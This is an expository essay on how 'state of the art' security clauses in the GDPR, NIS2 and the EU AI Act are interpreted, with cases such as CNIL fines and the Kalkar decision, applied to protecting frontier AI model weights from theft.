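# "State of the art" clauses in cybersecurity law and the security of AI model weights

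## What a state of the art clause is

A state of the art clause is a legal provision that ties the required security to the technology of the time instead of listing measures. Several European laws contain one. The best known is in Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which has applied since 25 May 2018. It requires every controller (the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data) to take security measures that fit the risk, "taking into account the state of the art". What an organisation must do to comply has changed since 2018 under the same wording.

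Suppose a company keeps a database of several million customers and lets its staff log in from home with only a username and a twelve-character password. In 2018 that login met the password recommendation that the CNIL, the French data protection authority, had issued in January 2017. A later CNIL decision (2023) repeats the recommendation's terms, under which a password used alone needs at least twelve characters, including upper and lower case letters, numbers and special characters. Today the same login exposes the company to a fine. The CNIL issued new guidance in April 2025, and according to Data Protection Report's *Cybersecurity and personal data* (2026), it now requires multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) for everyone who can reach a database of that size remotely, with inspections from 2026. The 2017 recommendation was the regulator's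 published view of how strong a password had to be. But calling the login lawful in 2018 is a fair interpretation rather than a ruling, because the recommendation was not binding and a database that large might have called for more even then.

The main change in between was that attackers had more success. Baker McKenzie's *France*, a law firm's note on the new guidance, cites the CNIL's figure that 80% of the major breaches identified in 2024 began with an employee's or contractor's account protected only by a password.

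Enforcement followed on 3 September 2026, when the CNIL fined a private hospital in the Loire €500,000, as Europrivacy's *Health data breach* (2026) reports. An attacker had used a single account's login to reach the records of 524,867 patients and the details of 202,246 people whom patients had named as trusted contacts. The CNIL faulted the hospital under Article 32 for letting outside doctors log in without multifactor authentication. It also found three other failings: any account could open every patient's file, nobody noticed the intruder for several days, and the hospital never directly told the trusted contacts. Still, the breach affected some 727,000 people, well short of several million, which suggests that the expectation of multifactor authentication already reaches smaller databases, at least where the data are medical.

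### Fixed rules and open standards

Legal theorists call a requirement a rule when its content is settled in advance, like a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. A standard, like "drive with due care", leaves whoever applies it to decide what it requires in each case. A state of the art clause is a standard. Before the GDPR, some European countries regulated data security by rule, and their experience explains much of the preference for standards.

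A technical annex to Italy's data protection code, the *Disciplinare tecnico in materia di misure minime di sicurezza* (2003), required passwords of eight characters, changed every six months, or every three for sensitive data. Organisations also had to update their protective software at least every six months, install patches at least once a year and back up data weekly. Poland's equivalent, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Administration's *Rozporządzenie Ministra Spraw Wewnętrznych i Administracji z dnia 29 kwietnia 2004 r* (2004), required passwords of six characters for the simplest systems and eight characters of mixed types for all others, changed at least every 30 days.

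One advantage of lists like these is that a company can quickly check whether it complies. *Data Protection, Information Privacy, and Security Measures* (Guarda, 2008) reports that in Italy, failing to adopt the minimum measures on the list was punishable by up to two years' detention or a fine of €10,000 to €50,000. Such a penalty is easier to defend when the offender could have read the exact requirement beforehand.

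Lists of required measures become outdated. The Polish rule applied until 25 May 2018, according to *Password Policy* (2017), a guide by the consultancy ODO 24, and by then its monthly changes were driving staff to write their passwords on sticky notes. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, forbid organisations to require periodic password changes or a mix of character types, according to *NIST password guidelines*, a summary by the software vendor Netwrix. A password used without a second factor must have at least fifteen characters. NIST's guidelines do not bind Polish companies, but a company that followed the Polish regulation exactly was doing two things that a leading standards body now forbids, so the list had begun to prescribe bad security.

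A list of required security measures can be amended, and Italy amended its list in 2008. The government issued a decree in June, parliament converted it into an act in August, the data protection authority (the Garante) consulted the Minister for Deregulation in November, and the new text appeared in the Official Journal on 9 December. Six months is quick for legislation, but the change was prompted by small firms' paperwork rather than by attackers, and it loosened the requirements. The Garante's *Simplifying the Security Measures Set Forth in the Technical Specifications* (2008) let small businesses and others with routine administrative data update their protective software once a year instead of twice, and back up monthly instead of weekly.

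Legislators who choose the open form want to avoid both problems. Schmitz's *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* explains that they want to leave room for improvements over time, since a provision that fixes a level of technology soon goes out of date. Even Italy's code, with its minimum list, also contained an open duty to take "suitable" measures in the light of technological innovation. Guarda thought it right that nobody had tried to list those measures, because they change constantly.

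The open form also has a drawback for the people who must comply. A French health website raised it in a case that ended with the CNIL's *Decision of the Restricted Committee No. SAN-2023-006 of 11 May 2023* (2023). Until October 2019, some of the site's pages sent visitors' answers to health quizzes over HTTP, the unencrypted web protocol. The company argued that the GDPR does not mention HTTPS, the encrypted version, that plain HTTP was normal market practice at the time, and that the CNIL could not punish it for ignoring a mere recommendation. The CNIL agreed that its recommendations were not mandatory, but held that they described the basic precautions that made up the state of the art.

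The company's objection has some merit, since guidance that isn't legally binding can still decide a case. But the objection is weaker because France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had been recommending HTTPS since 2013. The episode also shows that when a statute contains only a standard, the detailed rules end up in guidance, which officials can rewrite without waiting for a parliament.

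### Three legal uses of the phrase

The phrase "state of the art" is older than cybersecurity law, and lawyers from different fields mean different things by it. In patent law it means the public knowledge that an examiner compares an invention with to decide whether the invention is new, including ideas that were published but never built.

In product liability, the state of the art is a defence. Under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

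In security law, the phrase helps determine how well an organisation must protect its systems. Schmitz describes the common meaning as the highest level of general development reached at a particular time, and notes that none of the EU's IT security laws defines it. The definitions used in patent law and product liability would not fit. Under the patent law meaning, a hospital would have to consider every security measure that any researcher had ever described, whether or not anyone sells it. In product liability, the manufacturer's defence depends on the state of the art when the product was released, whereas a data controller has to keep its protection current for as long as it holds the data. Regulators apply this security duty to databases, and it might also apply to AI models.

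### Suitable measures, not perfect protection

Civil lawyers distinguish a duty of means from a duty of result. A surgeon has a duty of means, because she must operate competently but does not promise a recovery. A courier who guarantees delivery by Friday has a duty of result and breaches it if the parcel arrives on Saturday, however hard he tried.

Article 32 creates a duty of means. The controller must provide "a level of security appropriate to the risk", which allows for some remaining risk, so a controller that took appropriate measures has met the duty even if a very good attacker gets through. In the Loire case, the theft prompted the CNIL to inspect the hospital, but the CNIL based its finding under Article 32 on the particular protections that were missing.

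The same logic works against controllers. The French health website had also stored its users' passwords with a method that relied partly on MD5, a scrambling function that, according to the CNIL, had not been state of the art since 2004. The company pointed out that there was no documented attack and called the risk hypothetical. The CNIL answered that an infringement of Article 32 does not require an attack or a data breach. A breach is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an infringement, which depends on whether the organisation's measures were what they should have been at the time.

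### Three EU laws and who enforces them

The GDPR protects people whose personal data others hold. National supervisory authorities enforce it, the CNIL among them, and they can inspect and fine.

NIS2, a directive the EU adopted in 2022, protects the networks and computer systems behind services that society depends on, such as energy, transport and health care. Each member state writes it into national law and names the authorities that supervise the organisations it covers. CNIL's *Annual report* (2026) mentions NIS2 as a further source of security duties for certain critical sectors. Because the two laws overlap, a large hospital may have to answer to two authorities for the same badly secured login page.

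The AI Act of 2024 protects health, safety and fundamental rights against harm from artificial intelligence. National authorities supervise most AI systems. In France, the CNIL already monitors prohibited uses and expects to supervise certain high-risk systems, for example in biometrics and employment. The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act classes the most capable of these as models with systemic risk and imposes extra duties on their providers, including cybersecurity.

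### What model weights are

For the company that builds such a model, the main thing to secure is the weights. A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Training starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them, over months and at great expense, until the arithmetic produces useful output. The resulting numbers are the weights, and they contain nearly all of the model's capabilities.

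Model weights are also just a file. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who steals that file gets the result of the training without paying for it. With suitable hardware, they can run the model without the developer's servers, so the developer can't apply filters, monitor usage or close their account. Some further training can often remove the model's learned refusals as well.

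A developer cannot recall stolen model weights, because it has no control over the thief's copy. After many other thefts, the owner can stop what was stolen from working. A bank can cancel a card, and an administrator can reset a password or revoke a key. Weights cannot be disabled this way because they run without anyone's continued permission. The developer can train a better model, but the thief can keep running the old one, and each further copy costs almost nothing. Medical records are similarly impossible to recall. The Loire hospital could block the stolen login, but it could not take back what the attacker had already extracted.

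A duty of means is an awkward fit for model weights, because a developer might do everything the law required and still lose the weights, and no later fine or improvement would undo the loss. Nearly all the duty's value therefore lies in the precautions it makes the developer take beforehand, which depend on how high a standard the state of the art turns out to be.

### The steps of applying the clause

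A security officer choosing protections and a judge reviewing them afterwards go through much the same steps:

1. Read the words of the particular law, since the GDPR, NIS2 and the AI Act do not phrase the duty alike.
2. Decide how advanced a measure must be: common practice, the best on the market, or the latest research.
3. Establish which measures of that kind were available on the date in question.
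4. Weigh them against the risk and the cost.
5. Prove the result to a regulator or a court.

The harder questions that follow are whether the duty rises when attacks improve, what it requires today of a company that holds frontier model weights, and how to draft a clause for a law or treaty with those weights in mind.

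## Reading the clause in the GDPR, NIS2 and the AI Act

The GDPR, NIS2 and the AI Act all refer to the state of the art, but their wording differs more than the shared phrase suggests. The GDPR and NIS2 include the phrase in the security duty itself. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device, the AI Act includes it in a different article from the one on cybersecurity. The Act's cybersecurity duty for the most capable general-purpose models does not mention the state of the art.

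| Provision | Who must act | Operative words | Factors named alongside | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Art. 25 (data protection by design) | Controller | Implement appropriate measures, "taking into account the state of the art" | Cost; nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing; risk to people | 25 May 2018 | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| GDPR Art. 32 (security) | Controller and processor | As Art. 25 | As Art. 25 | 25 May 2018 | As Art. 25 |
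| NIS2 Art. 21(1) | Essential and important entities, through national law | Take appropriate and proportionate measures, "taking into account the state-of-the-art" | Standards; cost; exposure to risk; size; likelihood and severity of incidents | Date of the national law, due by 17 October 2024 | National law must allow at least €10 million or 2% (essential), €7 million or 1.4% (important) |
| AI Act Art. 8(1), with recital 74 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Comply with the requirements, "taking into account" the generally acknowledged state of the art | Intended purpose; the provider's risk management system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
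| AI Act Art. 15 | As Art. 8(1) | Achieve an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity | Relevant circumstances and risks | As Art. 8(1) | As Art. 8(1) |
| AI Act Art. 55(1)(d), with recital 115 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity protection | None in the article; circumstances and risks in the recital | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) | €15 million or 3% |

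The ceiling is normally the higher of the two figures. For breaches of the high-risk duties, smaller companies get the lower one.

### Who must act, and what a breach can cost

Article 32 of the GDPR, *Security of processing*, binds processors as well as controllers. A processor handles personal data on someone else's behalf, as a cloud host or payroll firm does. Article 25 binds only controllers, but it applies earlier, while the controller is still deciding how to process the data. A hospital has to consider the state of the art before it buys a records system and for as long as it runs the system.

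The fine in the table is from the GDPR's lower tier. Poor security can also breach the principle of integrity and confidentiality in Article 5, for which the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of turnover, so the maximum may be twice the figure in the table.

NIS2, as reproduced in Prighter's *Article 21 Cybersecurity risk-management measures*, requires member states to ensure that the organisations it covers protect their systems, so a power company has this duty only once its own country has passed a law. Several countries were late, and CMS's *NIS-2* (March 2026), a law firm's presentation, still listed Bulgaria, France, Ireland and Luxembourg among those that had not finished.

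Article 21 also lists ten subjects that the measures must cover at a minimum, including incident handling, backups, supply chain security and, where appropriate, multifactor authentication. Unlike the old Italian and Polish lists, this one sets no numerical requirements. An organisation must therefore have backups, but it has to work out how good they must be from the state of the art, the risk and the cost. For some businesses, such as cloud and data centre providers, the directive required the European Commission to set the technical requirements.

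The duty also reaches companies that NIS2 does not cover. RAK LAW's *NIS2 & Lieferkettensicherheit* (2026), another law firm's presentation, describes how covered companies pass their obligations on to suppliers through security questionnaires and contract terms. A small software firm may first encounter the state-of-the-art requirement in a customer's contract, with no regulator involved.

The AI Act's maximum fines are higher than those in NIS2. *EU AI Act Decoded*, an overview by the law firm Steptoe, gives a maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of a high-risk provider's obligations. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives the same figures for providers of general-purpose models, whom the Commission can fine only if they acted intentionally or negligently. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to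 €400 million for breaching Article 32 of the GDPR and up to €600 million under the AI Act.

A start-up with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000 over a high-risk system, because the Act caps fines for small firms at the lower of its two limits. Article 101 has no such rule, so the same start-up could in principle be fined €15 million over a general-purpose model. That could matter for a new laboratory, which may hold valuable weights long before it earns much.

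### "Taking into account" and "complying with"

Article 32 of the GDPR requires the controller to implement measures that give a level of security appropriate to the risk. The state of the art is one of several factors to consider in choosing those measures, not a requirement in itself. For example, a sports club might keep the email addresses of 300 members. It considers hardware security keys, small devices that prove who is logging in, but decides that they cost more than the risk justifies. It gives its volunteers an app that generates login codes instead. The article allows the club to choose this weaker option after considering the stronger one.

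The phrase still has some force. A club that never checked what measures were available has not taken the state of the art into account. A clinic with 300 psychiatric files could not defend the same saving as the club, because it would leave a far more serious risk. The article allows security below the state of the art only as far as the other factors justify it.

A duty to comply with the state of the art, by contrast, makes the state of the art the level that a measure has to reach. Germany's NIS2 legislation comes close to this. The government's bill, published as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025), put the security duty in section 30 of the BSI Act, the statute of the federal cybersecurity office. Under the bill, security measures "sollen den Stand der Technik einhalten" (should comply with the state of the art). The same sentence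 uses a weaker verb for European and international standards, which the measures should "berücksichtigen" (take into account).

NIS2 applies the same phrase, "taking into account", to both the state of the art and the standards. The German drafters separated the two and gave the state of the art the stronger verb, which strongly suggests that they meant it to be more binding. Section 30 has been in force since 6 December 2025, according to *Section 30 BSIG*, a compliance consultancy's guide. Parliament changed parts of the bill before passing it, so anyone relying on the exact verbs should check them against the promulgated text.

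The bill also moves the cost. In NIS2, cost stands beside the state of the art as something to consider in setting the level of security. In the German version it belongs to a separate test of whether the measures are proportionate, along with the organisation's size, its exposure and the likely harm. This changes the order of the reasoning. Take a water utility whose pump software is too old for multifactor authentication and would cost €2 million to replace:

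- Under the directive's wording, the utility weighs everything together and may conclude that cutting the old software off from the internet gives an appropriate level of security.
- Under the German wording, it starts from a shortfall and has to show why closing the gap would be disproportionate.

Both routes may end with the same isolated software, but they differ in how much the utility has to explain. The bill requires it to document its compliance either way.

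The German duty is also weaker than a plain "must". In German statutes, "sollen" usually creates a duty that applies in ordinary cases but allows exceptions in unusual ones. The same sentence of the statute uses "müssen" (must) to require that the measures address all kinds of hazard. The two formulas therefore differ, but less than they appear to in the English translations.

The gap is wider still for critical facilities. Section 31 of the bill treats more demanding measures as proportionate unless the effort is out of proportion to the consequences of a failure. If the utility supplies a large city, €2 million will probably not look excessive.

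### How the state of the art enters the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity. The phrase "state of the art" does not appear in the article, so the text does not support reading it as a state of the art requirement. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* reproduces the article with its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's reasons.

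The phrase appears in two other places, Article 8(1) and recital 74. Article 8(1) requires high-risk systems to comply with the requirements in that part of the Act, including Article 15, taking into account their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies. Recital 74 is stricter, calling for an appropriate level "in accordance with the generally acknowledged state of the art". But recitals do not bind in the way that articles do, so the weaker wording of Article 8(1) should prevail, and quoting recital 74 alone overstates the duty.

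Article 8(1) is weaker than Article 32 of the GDPR in two further ways. The phrase "generally acknowledged" seems to exclude methods that only a few specialists accept. The article also refers to the state of the art in AI without mentioning security. That wording fits defences against AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning (planting false examples in the training data), better than it fits ordinary protections like login checks. A court would probably still include ordinary protections, since under recital 76 providers should consider the underlying computer infrastructure, but it would have to rely on interpretation to do so.

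Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret "appropriate" in Article 15 by reading it with Articles 8 and 9. Article 9 requires continuous risk management and allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. They add that nobody can foresee every attack, because attackers adapt to each defence. They conclude that the provider must regularly reassess the appropriate level of robustness, which means resilience against errors and faults. The same should hold for cybersecurity, because Article 8(1) governs both.

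They also argue that the Act sets a lower standard for security than for robustness. Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, but only "resilient" against attackers. They suggest this is because a provider has more control over its own mistakes than over attackers. The comparison isn't conclusive, because "as resilient as possible" can also be read as a concession that the unqualified "resilient" doesn't make. The difference matters little in practice, since the next sentence of Article 15 makes the security measures depend on the circumstances and the risks.

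A more practical gap concerns organisational measures, such as deciding who may open which files. The GDPR and NIS2 both require such measures, but Article 15 of the AI Act mentions only "technical solutions" for cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether the Act implies organisational measures as well. Deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, have a separate duty to take both kinds of measures, which Nolte and colleagues see as a partial remedy. At the Loire hospital, where any account could open every patient's file, a purely technical duty would have covered only part of the problem.

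Theft also fits Article 15 awkwardly. The article's main sentence protects against people who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance", and copying a file alters none of these. Theft is covered only through "confidentiality attacks", one item in a list of threats that the technical solutions must address where appropriate. Nolte and colleagues count the theft of model weights among the dangers that the article covers, which is a sensible reading, though the drafters were mainly thinking about manipulation.

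### "Adequate" protection for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act deals with theft more directly. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must ensure "an adequate level" of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 lists model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases among the risks, and suggests securing the weights.

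Article 8(1) cannot supply the missing phrase, because it governs only high-risk systems. The omission looks deliberate at first sight, since another point in the same paragraph, Article 55(1)(a), requires providers to evaluate their models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and the drafters did not repeat the phrase for cybersecurity. It is uncertain how much to infer from this, because the rules on general-purpose models entered the Act late, in difficult negotiations. Nolte and colleagues offer that history as a possible reason why these models have no robustness duty either.

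It is harder to tell whether "adequate" means less than "appropriate". Nolte and colleagues give arguments for both answers. In an English dictionary, "adequate" suggests enough to pass, while "appropriate" suggests the right level for the situation. They suggest that a lower standard might even make sense for general-purpose models, because models with so many uses have risks that are harder to identify than those of a system built for one job.

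However, recital 115 uses both words together, referring to "adequate" solutions that are "appropriate" to the risks, and many other language versions use a single word in both articles: "angemessen" in German, "approprié" in French, "adecuado" in Spanish and "adeguato" in Italian. The paper leaves the question open and calls for technical standards to settle it.

The case for equal standards is stronger. All language versions of an EU law have equal authority, so a distinction that exists in English but not in German or French is a poor basis for a lower duty. The practical argument for a lower standard is also weak for model weights, because a general-purpose model's many uses make it harder to predict how people will trick or misuse it, but no harder to foresee that someone might steal the file.

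If the two words mean the same thing, the protection has to fit the risk, and the state of the art matters as evidence of what a careful provider could have done. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives this reading some support. It bans systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate safeguards against that outcome. A recital explains that safeguards count as adequate if they align with "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably work. The exception does not cover systems intended to produce such images.

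That recital concerns a different article, so it cannot determine what Article 55 means, but it does show that the legislature measured adequacy partly by the state of the art elsewhere in the Act. For now, most of the detail on Article 55 comes from the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code for providers of these models.

### A clause for a single measure

All these provisions leave open which measures an organisation needs. A legislator can instead name a measure and use the state of the art only to set the standard it must meet. For example, Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements, requires manufacturers to protect the confidentiality of data, such as by encrypting it with "state of the art mechanisms".

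A clause that names a measure such as encryption is easier to check, because an auditor can compare a smart lock's encryption method with the methods that cryptographers currently recommend. If researchers break a method, it stops being state of the art without an amendment to the law. But the clause covers only what it names, so other requirements have to deal with problems like a weak password that lets an attacker get the keys to a product with excellent encryption. The encryption clause is also less strict than it looks, because it mentions encryption only as an example and the manufacturer's own risk assessment determines what the product needs.

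The AI Act sometimes lets developers use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias in their systems. One condition is that they protect the data with "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures", including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. The rule originally covered high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus extended it to other AI systems and models. It requires state-of-the-art measures directly, without the words "taking into account" or any mention of cost. The Act therefore requires state-of-the-art protection for data used to test a model for bias, but "adequate" protection for the weights of the most capable models.

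A high-risk system that falls under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. This rule predates the Omnibus, which only made it more visible by adding a paragraph to the AI Act. A manufacturer who takes this route may never have to argue about the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI.

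### The dates after the 2026 postponement

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU said the delay was needed because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. An open duty is hard to apply without them, since providers would look to the standards to learn what "appropriate" means.

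Some systems will remain exempt from the duty after the new dates. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling units without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years while attacks on it improve. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

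Article 15 no longer applies directly to industrial machinery. The Commission is to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. By August 2027 it must also specify where other product laws already protect people well enough for it to limit parts of the AI Act, which may include Article 15.

The postponement does not affect Article 55. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* records, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

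## Deciding how advanced a measure must be

The GDPR, NIS2 and the AI Act do not define "state of the art". It could mean what most competent organisations already do, the best product on the market, or the newest laboratory result. A hospital that sends its doctors login codes by text message might meet the first standard but not the second. The most developed answer comes from a German case about a nuclear reactor.

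### The three levels in the Kalkar decision

In December 1972 German authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder at Kalkar, a reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology, and an appeal court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978, BVerfGE 49, 89), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the open wording, reasoning that fixed safety rules would hold back technical development and leave people less well protected.

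In explaining why, they described three phrases that a legislature can use to keep a law in step with technology.

The least demanding level is "generally accepted rules of technology". To apply it, a court only has to find out what most practitioners think. Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, describes these rules as methods that have proved themselves in practice. A published technical standard is good evidence of them because, as Schmitz notes, German law presumes that such standards state the accepted rules unless someone shows otherwise. The rules are therefore easy to prove, but they lag behind what engineers can already do.

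"State of the art" is the middle level. A measure can reach it before practitioners generally recognise it. The judges conceded that this makes the facts harder to establish, because a survey of common practice is no longer enough and the court has to enter into disputes among technicians. As a minimum, Marburger requires tests to have shown that the measure is suitable for practical use, though it need not have prevailed in practice. The evidence at this level is therefore trial results and comparisons with competing measures.

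The Atomic Energy Act used the highest level, "state of science and technology". This level includes the latest scientific knowledge, even if nobody can yet build or buy the measures it requires. According to Marburger, an outsider's finding counts in principle as much as the prevailing view, and findings from other disciplines count too. He rightly excludes untested theories, because if speculation counted, the level meant to give the most safety would let in more errors than the two below it.

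That level suits a licensing system, because an authority can refuse to license a reactor until the necessary precaution exists. It is poorly suited to a hospital, which already holds patients' records and has to protect them with measures available today.

The judges did not strictly need the middle level to decide the case, and they said little about it. Their scale has lasted because they presented it as a set of options for technical safety law in general, and because German statutes kept using its phrases. Section 30 of the BSI Act, Germany's version of the NIS2 duty, uses the middle one. The scale also reaches companies through a guideline from TeleTrusT, the German IT security association. TeleTrusT's *State of the art* explains the published method by which the guideline rates individual measures. Slides from the Austrian consultancy uninet, *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik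 zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), show that the guideline builds on the Kalkar levels and defines the state of the art as the best performance available on the market. The guideline has no legal force, but Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025) reports that auditors, purchasers and supervisory authorities often refer to it.

### The life of a measure

A security measure moves along this scale as it ages. TeleTrusT's account, which Schmitz quotes, has four stages:

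1. Researchers develop the measure, and it belongs to the state of science and technology.
2. Someone brings it to market, and it becomes state of the art.
3. Use and recognition spread until it belongs to the generally accepted rules.
4. Experts stop recognising it, and nobody should use it any longer.

The French health website still partly relied on MD5 for its passwords years after MD5 had reached the fourth stage. Wide use is therefore poor evidence that a measure is still acceptable, because old methods stay installed long after experts have abandoned them.

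The second stage needs a qualification, because vendors also launch bad products. Reaching the market only makes a measure a candidate. It must also perform better than the alternatives, and, on Marburger's account, tests must confirm that it does.

The third stage can also mislead by suggesting that a measure stops being state of the art once everyone has it. If the best measure on the market is also the most common one, it meets both levels, and it drops to the lower one only when a better measure becomes available.

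In practice, it can be unclear which category a measure belongs to. In April 2025, uninet's slides classified multifactor authentication as state of the art and, in an example labelled as constructed, classified post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers) as not yet state of the art. But Google's Chrome browser had enabled a post-quantum method by default in 2024, so an expert witness could have argued for either classification.

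### Whether the scale works for EU law

Schmitz argues that the three levels can apply to a database as well as to a reactor, because they do not depend on any particular technology. They also fit the way the EU laws treat cost. Article 32 of the GDPR lists cost as a separate factor, which suggests that the state of the art is an objective standard based on what the market generally offers, regardless of what a particular company can afford. The company's limited means may then be a reason for doing less.

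Her paper is not entirely consistent on this. At one point it equates the state of the art with at least the best technique available "to the operator in question", which would make the level vary with the operator. The objective reading is better, because otherwise a poor clinic and a rich one would face different states of the art on the same day, and the poor clinic's lack of money would count in its favour twice.

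There are two objections to borrowing the scale. First, a German constitutional ruling does not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which interprets EU terms independently of national law. Second, the language versions of the GDPR differ. The German text uses "Stand der Technik", the exact phrase from the middle level, but the French text refers to "l'état des connaissances", the state of knowledge, which sounds closer to the highest level. I would not put much weight on the French wording, though, because the same article also lists the cost of implementation as a factor, which only makes sense for measures that somebody can implement. The middle level remains the most sensible reading of the GDPR and NIS2, though a court could still reject it.

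Other fields of EU law give the same or similar words a different content.

### Accepted good practice in medical devices

EU law requires medical device manufacturers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". *MDCG 2021-5 Rev. 1* (2024), the Medical Device Coordination Group's official guidance on standards for these devices, collects several non-binding definitions of the term. The one from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, is the developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". A note adds that this means what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, and "does not necessarily imply the most technologically advanced solution".

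This definition is close to the lowest level on the German scale. The same standard can also be evidence of different levels under the two systems. The Coordination Group says that people commonly take the latest version of a standard to reflect the state of the art. Schmitz says that a standard creates a presumption only about the generally accepted rules, one level below the state of the art.

The best argument for the medical definition is that new things fail in ways nobody has seen yet. A surgeon has good reason to prefer an implant with ten years of results to one that came out last month. An example in security is SIKE, a post-quantum encryption method. It was still a candidate in NIST's selection process in 2022 when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke one version of it in about an hour on a single processor core. A company that had rushed to rely on SIKE alone would have been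 worse off than one using older encryption.

Unlike implants, cybersecurity measures face attackers, who study the defences that most organisations use. A defence can therefore remain generally accepted after it has weakened. Login codes sent by text message, for example, stayed common for years after NIST warned about them in 2016.

The AI Act's wording strongly supports the medical reading for high-risk systems. Article 8(1) refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", a phrase the ISO note gives as another name for what it defines. Schmitz's slides on the Commission's original proposal, *The AI Act, Cybersecurity and the State of the Art*, apply the three German levels instead, although the proposal already contained the words "generally acknowledged". Those words most likely lower the standard towards accepted practice.

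### Best available techniques in industry

Directive 2010/75/EU, the EU's law on industrial emissions, requires factories to have permits based on "best available techniques". In *Ilva and Others*, an Advocate General's opinion for the Court of Justice on a steelworks in Taranto, Kokott (2023) quotes the definition as it then stood. The techniques must represent the most effective and advanced stage of development and be suitable in practice. "Best" means most effective in achieving a high general level of protection for the environment.

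The directive also defines "available", which the security laws do not. Industry must have developed the technique on a scale that allows its use in the sector concerned, under economically and technically viable conditions, taking costs and advantages into account. The operator must also have reasonable access to the technique, whether or not anyone uses or produces it in the operator's own country.

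That last point is a large part of the definition's appeal. Steelmakers in one country cannot keep their duty low by all declining to modernise, because a filter that works in a comparable plant abroad still counts. An operator can also fairly object to a demand for equipment that exists only as a prototype. Officials publish reference documents listing the techniques that qualify, and revise them from time to time.

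Schmitz reports a consensus in German emissions law that the state of the art corresponds at least to the best available techniques. The two standards are close but treat cost differently. A technique that the sector cannot viably afford is not "available" under the directive, but it may well be state of the art under the GDPR, and a controller that wants to use a weaker measure has to argue that the cost justifies it.

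### The forefront in the Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has the most demanding of the rival definitions. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best for assessing and reducing that risk at a given time.

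A third entry defines a measure as "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it is best practice, state of the art, or something more innovative that goes beyond the state of the art. Best practice can therefore be enough, but the chapter's first recital says that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. Few security measures rule out theft conclusively. A provider that relies on a particular measure of any of these three kinds must also keep a record of why it chose that measure, which the AI Office can ask to see.

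One reason to set the level this high is that only a few companies build these models, and they compete with each other. If the state of the art were only what they all accept, they could keep it low without any agreement, by each waiting for the others to adopt a measure first. Schmitz has a similar worry about security standards that industry associations write for their own sectors, because an association wants approval for what its members regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art. A stolen model also cannot be recalled, so waiting for a measure to become common could allow irreversible thefts that the measure would have prevented.

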